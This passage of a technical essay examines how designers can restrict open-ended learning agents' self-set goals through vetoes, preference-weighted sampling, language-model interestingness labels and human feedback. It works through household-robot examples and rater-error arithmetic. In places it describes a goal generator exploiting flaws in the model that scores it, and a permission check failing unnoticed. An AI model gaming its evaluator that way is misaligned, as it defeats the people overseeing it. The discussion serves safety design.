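That range is at most a hint, because an infeasible map passes its tiles to its offspring, whereas a disfavoured goal affects other goals only through skill in the shared network. A veto might reduce exploration less here than in map design, because practice on permitted goals can supply the missing skill. Or it might reduce exploration more, because some goals are impossible without that skill, as when an agent that cannot open a jar needs what is inside.

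Exclusion is also weaker in evolutionary search than in a goal sampler, because the program builds and checks every map before giving the unplayable ones a score of zero. With one parent per map, about 68 of the 100 large maps in the final generation were unplayable even under exclusion, because playable parents kept producing unplayable offspring. To match a hard veto, the program would have to predict that a map was unplayable before building it.

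The most successful method on large maps also relied on a measure of how badly each map broke the rules. An agent could use a similar measure for a goal whose danger varies by degree. If the goal is to carry a pan that is too hot, for example, the agent could practise with cooler pans first. There is no obvious equivalent for a drawer that the owner wants left shut.

### Control and creativity

There is also a broader disagreement about whether people can restrict a system that invents its own goals without making it less inventive. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that both want a particular new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and sooner or later someone publishes a better weapon. In the other, an agency decides what everyone works on, and progress almost stops. They do not claim to know the right balance, and their evidence is mixed.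 Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer an open-ended process after the fact. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great damage to other wildlife and left the pest alone.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it may be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people value art, justice and friendship, and use birth control. By this argument, a designer who vetoes everything outside today's preferences could rule out goals that people would later endorse. The best reply is that an agent that outgrows its incentives need not end up with better goals, since Ecoffet and colleagues themselves accept that an agent can be extremely capable and still pursue something worthless. Human history is also a single case, and the people judging whether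 it turned out well are products of it.

Their most useful proposal for a designer is a test called selective discovery. Given lists of wanted and unwanted behaviours, the program has to become good at the wanted ones without ever finding a good solution to an unwanted one. In a simpler version, it has to find as many new behaviours as possible without once trying a robot controller that crashes into a wall. They did not run the test. It would measure exploration and pursuit together, but the result would depend heavily on the lists, because a wanted behaviour may require an unwanted one. For example, if getting jam from a jar is wanted and removing the lid is unwanted, no sampler can pass unless someone else opens the jar.

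Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the strongest case for open-endedness. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new but can predict better after studying earlier ones. They argue that any AI able to outperform humans across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because it will have to discover things that no existing data contains. They also say that safety research should proceed alongside this work and that nobody should build an open-ended system that people cannot guide. They add that nobody yet knows how to guide such a system without ending its open-endedness.

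Their definition of open-endedness doesn't require access to every goal, so an agent with a veto can still be open-ended as long as the permitted goals keep yielding something new. In a small world, they may stop doing so. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants and still began to run out of novelty after about a month. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. A veto that removes part of an already limited space could make novelty run out sooner. Open-endedness matters less for a household robot if its owner is content with a machine that learns 200 useful things and then stops.

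Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work has to come before deployment and that doing it alongside development is not enough. Their main reason is that a safety check covers only what the system has produced so far. If an open-ended system keeps surprising its observers, a later product may exceed the acceptable risk even though every earlier one passed. A fixed list of vetoed goals has the same weakness. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe, and rejecting or penalising anything outside it. They also suggest a budget for how much each new product may differ from the last.

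They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent. Its users have published more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit reported 512 vulnerabilities in the registry that holds them. This is good evidence that an ecosystem can grow faster than people can check it, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because nobody knows what a more carefully checked registry would have contained. The claim also seems too strong for dull goals, since OMNI's agent learned more tasks in the same number of steps with the penalty than without it. The trade-off is real for a dangerous goal that is also a stepping stone, as in the jar example.

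The strongest objection to their position, which they report themselves, is that constraints on an open-ended system may fail to hold and still be restrictive enough to destroy its benefits. They answer that they do not want broad limits on development, and that art and games can tolerate freer exploration than robotics or medicine. This is reasonable as policy, but a single badly chosen multiplier can have both faults. In the version of the jar example where the robot needs 500 attempts to learn the lid and learns nothing from fewer, a multiplier of 0.05 lets it pursue the lid about 220 times, and it gets no closer to the jam than it would under a veto.

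## How language models judge which goals are interesting

Reweighting and vetoes both need a label for each goal, and in OMNI the labels come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues used an existing model without further training. They described the situation in a prompt and asked the model to label the goals. They expected this to work because people often write about what they find interesting or boring, and the model had been trained on a vast amount of that writing.

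### What the model receives and returns

The prompt contains instructions that the agent wants to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible, a description of the environment, a list of tasks that the agent does well and a list of candidate tasks. For each candidate, the model returns "True" for interesting or "False" for boring. The 2023 experiments used GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI, where the model also had to write out its reasoning before answering. In Crafter, if an answer broke the format or skipped tasks, the program queried the model again.

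Both prompts also included three worked examples. In one Crafter example, the agent can already collect wood, so collecting one, two or three pieces is marked as boring and making a stone sword as interesting. The 90 boring tasks in the main experiment were repeats of this kind, so GPT-3 only had to continue the pattern in the prompt. The BabyAI examples also mark new combinations of known instructions as boring. Good labels in these two games are therefore weak evidence that the models could judge what people find interesting without such examples.

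A third experiment used no worked examples. In AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen, GPT-4 received a list of the tasks the agent could and could not do and suggested new ones, such as slicing a potato. Over ten runs, the agent learned a median of 13 tasks with these suggestions, compared with 2 for learning progress alone and 0 for uniform sampling. But both other methods drew on randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten steps in a row. One published example involves breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up a loaf. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped mainly because they were easier rather than more interesting.

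### Sorting a whole list of goals

One prompt is not enough to sort a long list. Suppose the agent can place stone but has never found a diamond. In another worked example, collecting one, two and three diamonds all count as interesting, because all three differ from placing stone. The agent would then have three versions of the same goal at full weight. OMNI avoids this by adding interesting tasks one at a time:

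1. The program sorts the tasks by the agent's success rate, smoothed over recent tests.
2. It takes the most successful task that has no label yet and labels it interesting.
3. It shows the model all the interesting tasks so far, described as tasks the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring beside them.
4. It labels those tasks boring and goes back to step 2 until every task has a label.

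For example, if "collect wood" has the highest success rate, the program labels it interesting without asking the model, because there is nothing yet to compare it with. The model then labels collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood as boring. The next unlabelled task might be "place table", which the program labels interesting before asking the model again. Without the model's labels, the next task could have been "collect 2 wood". The program queries the model about once per interesting task and stores the answers for reuse.

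This procedure always labels the agent's best task interesting, even if the agent has mastered it. The sampler still gives a mastered task little practice unless the agent starts to forget it. The label "interesting" therefore identifies the best-learned task of its kind and doesn't mean that the agent should practise it now.

The labels also change as the agent learns. Before the agent finds a diamond, its success rate is zero on both "collect diamond" and "collect 3 diamonds", and the published steps include no rule for breaking ties. If the program takes the harder task first, the model will probably label the easier one boring. Once the agent sometimes succeeds at collecting a single diamond, that task moves up the order and the two labels swap. This correction depends on OMNI's periodic tests, which include boring tasks. If a designer vetoed boring goals and stopped testing them, the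 mistaken label could last for the rest of training.

### Comparison with hand-made labels

To check the model's labels, Zhang and colleagues used OMNI's oracle version, whose labels they set by hand. They labelled only the 15 original tasks as interesting in Crafter, and only tasks with a single instruction in BabyAI. Agents trained with the model's labels did about as well as agents trained with the oracle's. Only one difference was statistically significant across four points in training, several measures and both games. With ten runs per method, the comparison could still have missed a small difference.

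The experimenters defined which tasks the oracle treats as boring, and nobody asked other people whether they agreed. The comparison also measured how much the agents learned, not how often the two sets of labels matched.

A much simpler method did equally well on the repeated tasks, where agents trained with it for 30 million steps did not differ significantly from OMNI's. The method turned each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped similar descriptions and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. A program evidently does not need a model of human interests to recognise that "collect 5 wood" repeats "collect wood".

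### Compound tasks and synonyms

Two harder tests added boring tasks of kinds that the published Crafter examples do not cover. In the compound test, each new task combined two interesting ones, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". In the synonym test, each new task was a rewording of an existing one, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The oracle counted synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting, which raised the number of interesting tasks from 15 to 90. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs of 30 million steps.

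| Sampler | Compound test: all tasks | Compound test: interesting (of 15) | Synonym test: all tasks | Synonym test: interesting (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 3 | 80 | 20 |
| Learning progress alone | 67 | 9 | 302 | 53 |
| OMNI | 96 | 11 | 307 | 66 |
| OMNI with a revised prompt | not run | not run | 393 | 66 |
| Oracle | 101 | 11 | 389 | 66 |

In the compound test, OMNI came close to the oracle, although some of the differences were significant. It did significantly better than the method that grouped similar descriptions. That method can overrate a long compound such as "collect wood and stone", because "collect coal" is worded more like "collect wood" than the compound is. An agent that can already collect both wood and stone has little to learn from the compound.

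In the synonym test, OMNI learned barely more tasks than learning progress alone. GPT-3 had labelled every synonym boring. Those labels would be sensible for an agent that understands English, but this one receives each task as an unordered set of words and is not told that "gather" means the same as "collect". When Zhang and colleagues explained this in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms interesting, and the agent learned 393 tasks, which was not significantly different from the oracle's total.

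The agent learned 66 interesting tasks in all three versions, so the original prompt did not reduce that number. Nearly all of the shortfall was in tasks that the oracle also labels boring. Perhaps an agent that practises "gather wood" at full weight also learns "gather 5 wood" through transfer. The agent's average success rate on interesting tasks was also lower with the original prompt, at 56% instead of 62%.

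These results also show that a boring label may do little to prevent learning. If GPT-3 labelled all the synonyms boring, at most about 15 of the 66 interesting tasks had full weight, and the agent learned the other 50 or so at a thousandth of their normal sampling weight. Overlapping wording, as in "gather wood" and "collect wood", probably helped.

The repair was simple, but an oracle had shown the experimenters that something was wrong. A designer whose agent invents its own goals would have no equivalent. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their labels when shown that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, even though they had not been told about the agent's language. Giving the model the agent's results could therefore catch some such mistakes, provided the agent still practises or tests the affected goals.

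### Agreement with people

OMNI-EPIC, the later system that invents its own tasks, does not provide a human test of interest either. The 50 participants in its study judged whether the robot in a video had completed its task. Faldor and colleagues used a language model to judge which of the learned tasks were interesting, and for the full system it judged that all of them were.

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with people's ratings. Each of 63 online participants rated 10 problems from a set of 18 school competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve language models each rated the same problems 20 times. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two random halves of the participants it was 0.72, so the best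 models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. However, the set is small and includes the control question "What is 28 + 13?", and one or two obviously dull problems can raise a correlation considerably.

The models did worse at matching how much people differ from one another. For each problem, Mishra and colleagues calculated how many points a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the spread of people's ratings. This distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the participants and 12.4 for the closest model, Mistral 7B. For the others it ranged from 15.6 to 21.9. GPT-5 and o3, two of the most capable models tested, were among the furthest away. Pooling the answers of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. A designer who wants to know whether people would disagree about a goal should therefore probably ask several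 models rather than ask one model repeatedly.

The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's reasons poorly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 contestants rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter in making a problem interesting. For each quality, their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", while most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers.

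Mishra and colleagues found that the squared correlation between each participant's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For models trained to reason at length before answering, it was 0.9 or higher. If such a model judges goals in the same way, its judgements mostly measure difficulty, which matters for samplers that already use learning progress. The model might then mark down an easy but useful goal, such as wiping the table.

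Agreement between models and people was weakest on problems that language models had written, the closest case to an agent with a goal generator. Thirty new participants rated some of these problems, and their ratings correlated best with those of GPT-OSS-120B, at only 0.336 (p = 0.109). On problems written by people, even the weakest model had an unsquared correlation of about 0.69. The p-value fits a sample of about 24 problems, which would put the true correlation between about −0.1 and 0.65. The drop therefore looks real, but its size is very uncertain.

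### Yes-or-no questions and comparisons

How a designer words the question also affects the answer. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, asked people and models whether each of 1,000 photographs was interesting. GPT-4o gave the same answer as most people for 92.9% of them, but this means little because almost all the answers were yes. Llama 3.2 answered yes even more often than GPT-4o and matched people on 97.1%.

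They then showed 2,500 pairs of photographs to 553 people, with five people judging each pair, and asked which photograph was more interesting. When GPT-4o was shown each pair in both orders, it chose whichever photograph came second both times for 36% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 73.8% on those where at least four of the five people agreed. If the excluded pairs are counted as guesses, overall agreement falls to about 60%.

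OMNI's questions are also yes-or-no, but its prompt lists the tasks to compare with and includes examples of boring ones, which should make the model less likely to answer yes every time. This tendency might help explain why the second interestingness check in OMNI-EPIC, which also used GPT-4o, discarded only one task in the run described in most detail. A designer could instead ask the model to compare pairs of tasks in both orders, and ignore answers that change with the order. Comparing every pair of the 105 learnable Crafter tasks this way would take 10,920 queries, whereas OMNI's procedure needs about 15. Comparing each new goal with only a few familiar ones would reduce the number of queries.

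Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or woman of a specified age from North America or Africa. GPT-4o gave the same answers in all eight roles for the 116 pairs that remained after they removed those affected by order. Describing a robot's owner in the prompt may therefore do little to adapt the labels to that owner's tastes. Photographs and mathematics problems are quite different from household chores, and newer models may do better, so these figures only roughly indicate how well a model would label goals.

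### Interesting goals that people would forbid

A goal can be unacceptable even when there is perfect agreement that it is interesting. Suppose a kitchen robot can already open the microwave and carry a pan. "Put the metal pan in the microwave and switch it on" is new to the robot but achievable with its current skills, so the robot's success rate rises quickly with practice. OMNI's rule gives this goal its full progress weight unless the language model labels it boring, and the published Crafter and BabyAI prompts contain no question about harm.

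The interestingness filter can even increase practice at such a goal. Suppose the robot has 15 harmless interesting goals, 90 dull goals and the pan goal, all with the same progress weight. With learning progress alone, the pan goal gets 1/106 of the practice, or 0.9%. With OMNI's multiplier on the dull goals, it gets

1 / (15 + 1 + 90 × 0.001) = 6.2%.

In a run of 66,667 episodes, the filter raises the number of attempts at the dangerous goal from about 630 to about 4,100. This is because the time the robot would have spent on dull goals is split among the remaining goals, including the dangerous one.

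The sorting procedure can make matters worse, because the label a goal gets can depend on which skill the robot happened to learn first. If the robot succeeds more often with the metal pan than with a glass bowl, the program labels the pan goal interesting first. The model may then label "heat the glass bowl in the microwave" a boring repeat, so the sampler suppresses the safe goal and keeps the dangerous one. If the robot is better with the bowl, the pan goal may be labelled boring instead.

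A language model might reject the pan goal without being told to, since developers train many models to avoid harmful suggestions. It might also judge that the goal is not worth learning. None of the studies described here tested this, because none asked people or models to judge harm. Even if the model did reject the goal, in OMNI it could only label the goal boring, and the sampler would still choose it about four times in the run.

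In OMNI-EPIC's generator prompt, Faldor and colleagues separate the request for harmless tasks from the request for interesting ones. This is better than relying on interest alone, but an instruction does not produce a verdict that anyone can check. Asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each finished proposal would give people a record of what the model allowed and why.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using feedback from people or another AI system to update the interestingness model so that it selects dangerous tasks less often, but they leave open how well this would work. Feedback could improve the labels, but there are good reasons to judge whether a goal is interesting separately from whether it is allowed. A goal becomes less interesting once the robot has learned something similar, but running a microwave with a metal pan inside is equally dangerous every time. It is also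 reasonable to base interest on the average person's taste, but someone who keeps medical letters in a drawer can forbid the robot to open it even if everyone else would find the letters interesting.

Judging permission also requires different information from judging interest. OMNI's model judges interest using information about what the agent can do. A model judging whether the robot may switch on the microwave needs information about what is inside it, who is nearby and what the owner has ruled out.

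## Training the interestingness model on human preferences

OMNI's language model learned what is interesting from text that people wrote for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues propose also training it on people's judgements of its output. They call the idea Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an agent on people's opinions of its behaviour. That method can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues think the same is true of interesting goals. The designer would start with a language model that already captures much of what interests people, ask people to evaluate its judgements, fine-tune it on their answers, and repeat as needed.

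The repetition is there because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A goal generator trained to score highly on the interestingness model could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, just as it could with a veto. A milder version of the problem occurs even without training the generator. If 100 goals are equally interesting and the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring goal will have an error of about 2.5 on average, and the sampler will favour it only because of that error.

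Older work on text suggests that training on people's judgements can work better than training on a ready-made substitute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes language models trained to continue a story in a positive and happy way. Some learned from people's choices among four continuations, and another learned from an existing classifier of positive reviews. Raters preferred the text of a model trained on human choices to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. About 5,000 human choices worked nearly as well as 20,000. In one version of the experiment, people kept rating the current model's output during training, which is the kind of loop Zhang and colleagues have in mind.

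As of October 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has built Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. The closest published systems use human judgements to steer exploration or to reward skills, but they do not repeatedly fine-tune an interestingness model that weights an agent's practice goals. The effect such a model could have on disfavoured goals therefore has to be worked out partly by arithmetic.

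### From comparisons to weights and vetoes

A common way to collect preferences is to show people two options and ask which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns these answers into scores. It gives each goal a score s and assumes that people choose goal A over goal B with probability

exp(s of A) / (exp(s of A) + exp(s of B)).

If "slice the bread" scores 2 and "rearrange the cutlery" scores 0, people would be expected to choose the first goal 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a language model calculates each score from the goal's description, it can also score goals that nobody has compared.

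The sampler can then give each goal a weight of

learning progress × exp(b × score),

where b sets how strongly preferences count. Relative to a favoured goal with the same progress, a disfavoured goal has a multiplier of exp(−b × gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores. When b is 1, this is simply the number of times people choose the disfavoured goal divided by the number of times they reject it. For the cutlery it is 12/88, or about 0.14.

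A designer can veto every goal that scores below a threshold, but comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the model's predictions, so a threshold of zero is arbitrary. One solution is to include "stand still and do nothing" among the goals that people compare, and to veto whatever scores clearly below it. People would probably rank putting a metal pan in a running microwave well below standing still, and rearranging cutlery somewhere near it. The program would have to recompute the score for standing still each time it retrained the model, because retraining can shift all the scores together.

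### The limit that rater error sets

With b = 1, OMNI's multiplier of 0.001 requires a score gap of 6.9, so people would have to choose the favoured goal 99.9% of the time. Real raters get tired, misread the question and press the wrong button. If they make such mistakes in 5% of comparisons, the favoured goal wins only 95% of the time, however bad the alternative is. The fitted gap is then

ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9,

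and the multiplier is about 0.05. Recruiting more raters does not help, because it only measures the 95% more precisely. In the pool of 15 favoured and 90 disfavoured goals with equal progress weights, the disfavoured share would be 24%, compared with 0.6% under OMNI's multiplier.

This limit applies when people compare good goals with bad ones and there are no goals in between. If there is also a middling goal, and people compare all three pairs equally often with the same 5% error rate, the fitted gap between best and worst grows to 4.6, which gives a multiplier of 0.01. The extra suppression is partly an artefact of the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap widens, whereas these raters make them at the same rate whatever the gap.

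Small samples can produce the opposite problem. Raters with a 5% error rate have a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 comparisons. The best-fitting gap is then infinite, and the program's rule for keeping scores within bounds determines the multiplier. A disfavoured goal could therefore end up with almost any weight, largely regardless of how much people dislike it.

### Stronger suppression from the same raters

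The easiest remedy is to raise b. With a gap of 2.9, setting b to 2.35 lowers the multiplier to 0.001. However, a higher b also magnifies every other gap, including those that reflect only a mild preference.

| How often people choose the favoured goal | Score gap | Multiplier, b = 1 | Multiplier, b = 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
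| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

A larger b also magnifies errors. Raters with a 5% error rate will make two to eight mistakes in 100 comparisons about 90% of the time. Across that range, the multiplier varies about fourfold when b is 1 and about thirtyfold when b is 2.35. The overrated goal from earlier, whose score is 2.5 too high, gets 12 times its proper weight when b is 1 and more than 350 times when b is 2.35.

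Another remedy is to let raters label a goal "never". Comparisons cannot express this, because a rater choosing between the metal pan and the drawer of medical letters must pick one even if both are unacceptable. Since the label applies to a single goal, the program can turn it into a veto without first working out a score.

Raters will also make mistakes with this label. If three raters check every goal independently and each misses 5% of unacceptable goals, excluding any goal that gets at least one "never" will miss only about one unacceptable goal in 8,000. But if each rater also wrongly presses "never" for 5% of harmless goals, the same rule will exclude 14% of those. Requiring two of the three to press "never" brings both error rates to about 0.7%. The real figures would be worse, because a misleading description is likely to fool all three raters.

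The closest experiment to a "never" label is in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026). Its agents, which include simulated two-legged and four-legged walkers, learn varied ways of moving without being given a task. A labeller either names the relevant kind of behaviour shown in each short clip, such as running, or marks the clip "irrelevant". The agent's reward rises with the predicted chance that its behaviour belongs to a relevant kind. In a round room where agents had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 chosen sectors, those trained on these labels covered the sectors consistently, while those trained on comparisons covered them much less well once there were four or more sectors.

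Hussonnois and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this result. As the number of categories grows, the chance that one comparison reveals anything about a relevant category shrinks in proportion, while the chance that one label does so stays about the same. Most of the labels came from a simulated person, but the researchers gave 400 themselves in about 20 minutes and got similar results. Their "irrelevant" label is weaker than a veto because it lowers a reward without excluding anything, and it covers both dull and dangerous behaviour.

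A designer can also train a separate permissibility model, so that one score doesn't have to measure both interest and acceptability. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach without human raters. It multiplies the agent's reward for learning varied movements by a second score, which is 1 if the robot's current state is acceptable and lower if it is not. For one task, a chatbot wrote the scoring rule as a few lines of code, which a person can read and check. For tasks with camera images, a model that matches pictures to text determined whether the image looked more like "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

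Without the second score, a simulated cheetah seen through a camera flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. When the method multiplied the reward for unacceptable states by zero, the cheetah rarely flipped and still covered about as much ground. Factors of 0.5 and 0.8 led to more flipping. Yang and colleagues warn that zero may restrict exploration too much in some cases. This comes close to a comparison of soft and hard rules, but the factor changes the reward for being in a state, not the chance of choosing a goal, so even a factor of zero doesn't prevent the cheetah from flipping. Each result also rests on only three runs.

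They then reversed the score at random to see how much its accuracy mattered. The cheetah flipped more as they reversed the score more often, but the ground it covered stayed at 29 on their scale until they reversed half the scores, which makes the score useless, and then fell only to 26.7. A designer who measured only exploration would have seen little sign that the permission score was failing.

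### Noisy comparisons that steer exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent can learn well from unreliable comparisons if the designer is careful about where training uses them. Its method, HuGE, teaches a robot one difficult task, such as opening a sliding cupboard, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. People say which of two situations the robot has already reached is closer to completing the task. HuGE trains a Bradley-Terry model on their answers and uses it to choose a situation for the robot to return to, favouring those that seem closest. The robot then explores at random from there.

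The human answers affect only this selection. The policy learns by hindsight relabelling from whatever the robot did, so a wrong answer sends the robot to a less useful place but does not teach it a wrong action. A setting like b controls how much the learned scores influence the selection, and at zero the selection is uniform.

On six simulated tasks, HuGE did about as well as a version that was always given the best place to explore from. In block stacking, it finished with the blocks in place, whereas an agent that used the same kind of comparisons as a reward made almost no progress. A real robot arm trained with HuGE learned to pick up and move objects using about 130 human comparisons and five imperfect demonstrations.

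Torne and colleagues tested HuGE's tolerance for error in a four-room maze by adding random noise to a simulated rater's distance estimates. With a noise level of 1, HuGE still reached the goal, but more slowly. If that figure is a standard deviation and each estimate has its own error, the rater would have picked the wrong one of two positions a room apart about 36% of the time. That error rate is tolerable for guiding a robot through a maze, but with b = 1 it would lower a disfavoured goal's multiplier only to 0.57.

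The separation in HuGE that protects the policy from people's bad answers also prevents their good answers from teaching it to avoid disfavoured goals. If the robot opens the drawer of medical letters while exploring, relabelling will teach it how to do so again, whatever people said about the drawer.

HuGE gives more direct guidance on how often people need to answer questions. Asking more often required more answers but let the agent learn in fewer steps. Five comparisons per round worked about as well as 100, while one per round was much worse. Training a model on the answers also required roughly half as many answers as sending the agent only to situations that people had picked.

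An agent's reward can instead include people's answers. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana added a weighted Bradley-Terry score to a reward for varied movement. Their agent explored a round room with four hazardous areas, and a controller then used the learned skills to reach random targets without any information about the hazards. The controller reached 98.5% of the targets at an average safety cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for skills learned without preferences. Because the preference score is added to the reward for variety rather than multiplied by it, a large enough reward for variety can always outweigh it.

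Skills learned with only 40 comparisons were about as badly aligned as those learned with none. Simulated raters supplied nearly all the preferences. The researchers also gave 1,400 answers themselves in an hour, and a scoring model trained on those answers produced broadly similar results. In a second version of the method, the user can change the balance between variety and preference after training without giving new answers. The exponent b in a goal sampler can likewise be changed without new scores.

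These experiments train a model of what people want, but people can also help an interestingness model judge whether a goal is different enough. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used human feedback to learn a measure of difference for searches that look for many good but varied solutions. Three of the five researchers had also worked on OMNI. The learned measure did better than measures learned without people and compared well with hand-made ones. It also made the output of an image generator much more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports similar benefits with another search method on standard test problems.

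Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, study the system closest to an agent that sets its own goals. Their program explores a continuous version of the Game of Life, in which patterns grow from simple local rules. They found that using a single way to describe the patterns biased the search towards discoveries a user might not care about. Their system organises several descriptions in a hierarchy, and it adapted to a user's preferences with very little feedback. A kitchen robot's interestingness model may face the same problem. If it represents every drawer identically, feedback cannot teach it to treat the drawer containing the letters differently.

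### Goals that raters rarely see

If people judge only the goals the agent currently practises, they will soon see those the model overrates but rarely those it underrates. Similarly, reviews of practice episodes reveal goals that should have been vetoed but not goals that were vetoed wrongly.

This problem gets worse as suppression becomes more effective. In the pool of 15 favoured and 90 disfavoured goals, with equal progress weights and a multiplier of 0.001, a random sample of 400 practice episodes contains two or three attempts at disfavoured goals, so at least 87 of the 90 would usually get no judgement.

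The solution is to separate the choice of what people judge from the choice of what the agent practises. When Hussonnois and colleagues showed their simulated labeller random clips, only 15% of the labels for one robot and 2% for another covered relevant behaviour. They then used the model's predictions to pick clips evenly from the relevant categories. This raised the share of labels covering relevant behaviour to more than half for every robot, and to 79% for one.

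That selection rule would be counterproductive for disfavoured goals, because it reduces the number of questions about behaviour that the model already rates as irrelevant. The designer would still need people to review a random sample of low-scoring goals, as with vetoed ones. With a fixed list, people could compare every goal. If each of the 105 goals appears in eight comparisons, people need to make 420 comparisons, which would take about 21 minutes at three seconds each. The researchers needed roughly three seconds per comparison for simple pictures of a path, and written goals might take longer.

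Raters can judge a goal's description without the agent attempting it. This is the only safe option for a dangerous goal on a real robot, and the only option for a vetoed goal that the agent has never tried. But raters have to imagine the result, and they may miss something that would be obvious in a video. For example, they might approve "Heat the leftovers" without realizing that the robot could put a foil container in the microwave.

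Real attempts show such side effects, but an unskilled robot's failures can mislead raters, as in the jar example. For a similar reason, the 2025 skill-discovery experiments collected no preferences at the start of training, when the agent's behaviour was too limited to be worth asking about. An attempt can also show promise that a description leaves out. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has nearly learned to peel an egg but has not yet earned any reward. A model with access to the attempt might detect this progress.

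None of these experiments compared judgements of descriptions with judgements of attempts. A reasonable compromise would be to have raters judge descriptions before the agent tries anything, then show them simulated attempts at the goals that remain in doubt. It would help to generate those attempts with a policy that can already achieve the goal, if one exists, but that requires the skill some people may not want the robot to have.

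A trained model can also extend people's judgements to goals they have never seen, but it may do so badly. Yang and colleagues examined a rival method that trains a classifier on videos of what the robot should and should not do. On the cheetah task, the classifier used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flipped ones. It then gave high scores to undesirable behaviour missing from the videos, and the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes.

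Choosing an interestingness model by testing it on human-written goals is also risky. Mishra and colleagues studied mathematics problems and found no significant relationship between how well a model matched people's judgments of human-written problems and how well it matched their judgments of problems written by language models. If an agent invents its own goals, people need to judge a sample of those goals.

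### A minority that objects

The raters in these experiments mostly had the same aim, so when their answers differed, someone had probably made a mistake. In HuGE's largest test, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers about the kitchen task, and the robot learned faster than it did with 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of raters does no harm, although the larger group also gave 60% more answers. The raters were also judging something that is nearly a matter of fact, such as whether a cupboard is closer to being open. If they were asked whether a robot should open someone's drawer, which is not a matter of fact, a rater who disagreed with the rest might have a good reason.

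For example, nine of ten raters might prefer that the robot practise sorting the drawer of medical letters rather than rearranging the cutlery. The tenth owns the letters and wants the drawer left shut. Pooling their answers gives the letters a preference rate of 90% and a score 2.2 above the cutlery. With b = 1 and equal progress, the robot then practises on the letters nine times as often. The strength of the owner's objection has no effect, because a comparison records only which option someone prefers.

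Ratings from 0 to 100 do record how strongly each person feels, but averaging them can still hide the owner's objection. If nine people rate the letters 80 and the owner rates them 0, the average is 72, so the letters still rank above the cutlery, which everyone rates 40.

The pooled answers do not show whether anyone objects. A rate of 90% could mean that one person in ten always says no, or that everyone agrees but makes a mistake one time in ten. Hussonnois and colleagues cite earlier work for the more general point that comparisons alone cannot separate several kinds of preference once they are mixed. The designer should therefore record who gave each answer and ask the same person some questions twice, because a real objection will recur and a mistake probably will not.

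A rule that lets any one person veto a goal protects minorities, but with many raters it also blocks harmless goals by mistake. If each of 100 raters mistakenly presses "never" 5% of the time, 99.4% of harmless goals will receive at least one veto. Asking each objector to confirm reduces this to 22%, and asking a third time reduces it to about 1%. But if people with a real objection also make mistakes 5% of the time, one in seven will fail to press "never" all three times, and their veto will be lost.

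An objector is easier to protect when the designer asks fewer people and chooses those the goal affects. In a household of four, a rule that lets any one person veto a goal by objecting and then confirming the objection once would wrongly exclude about 1% of harmless goals and catch a single person's real objection 90% of the time. These figures again assume that mistakes are independent, which fails if the wording misleads the same person twice. The household would also have to consider people outside it, such as a guest whose letters are in the drawer.

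## Combining exclusion with weights, and choosing between them

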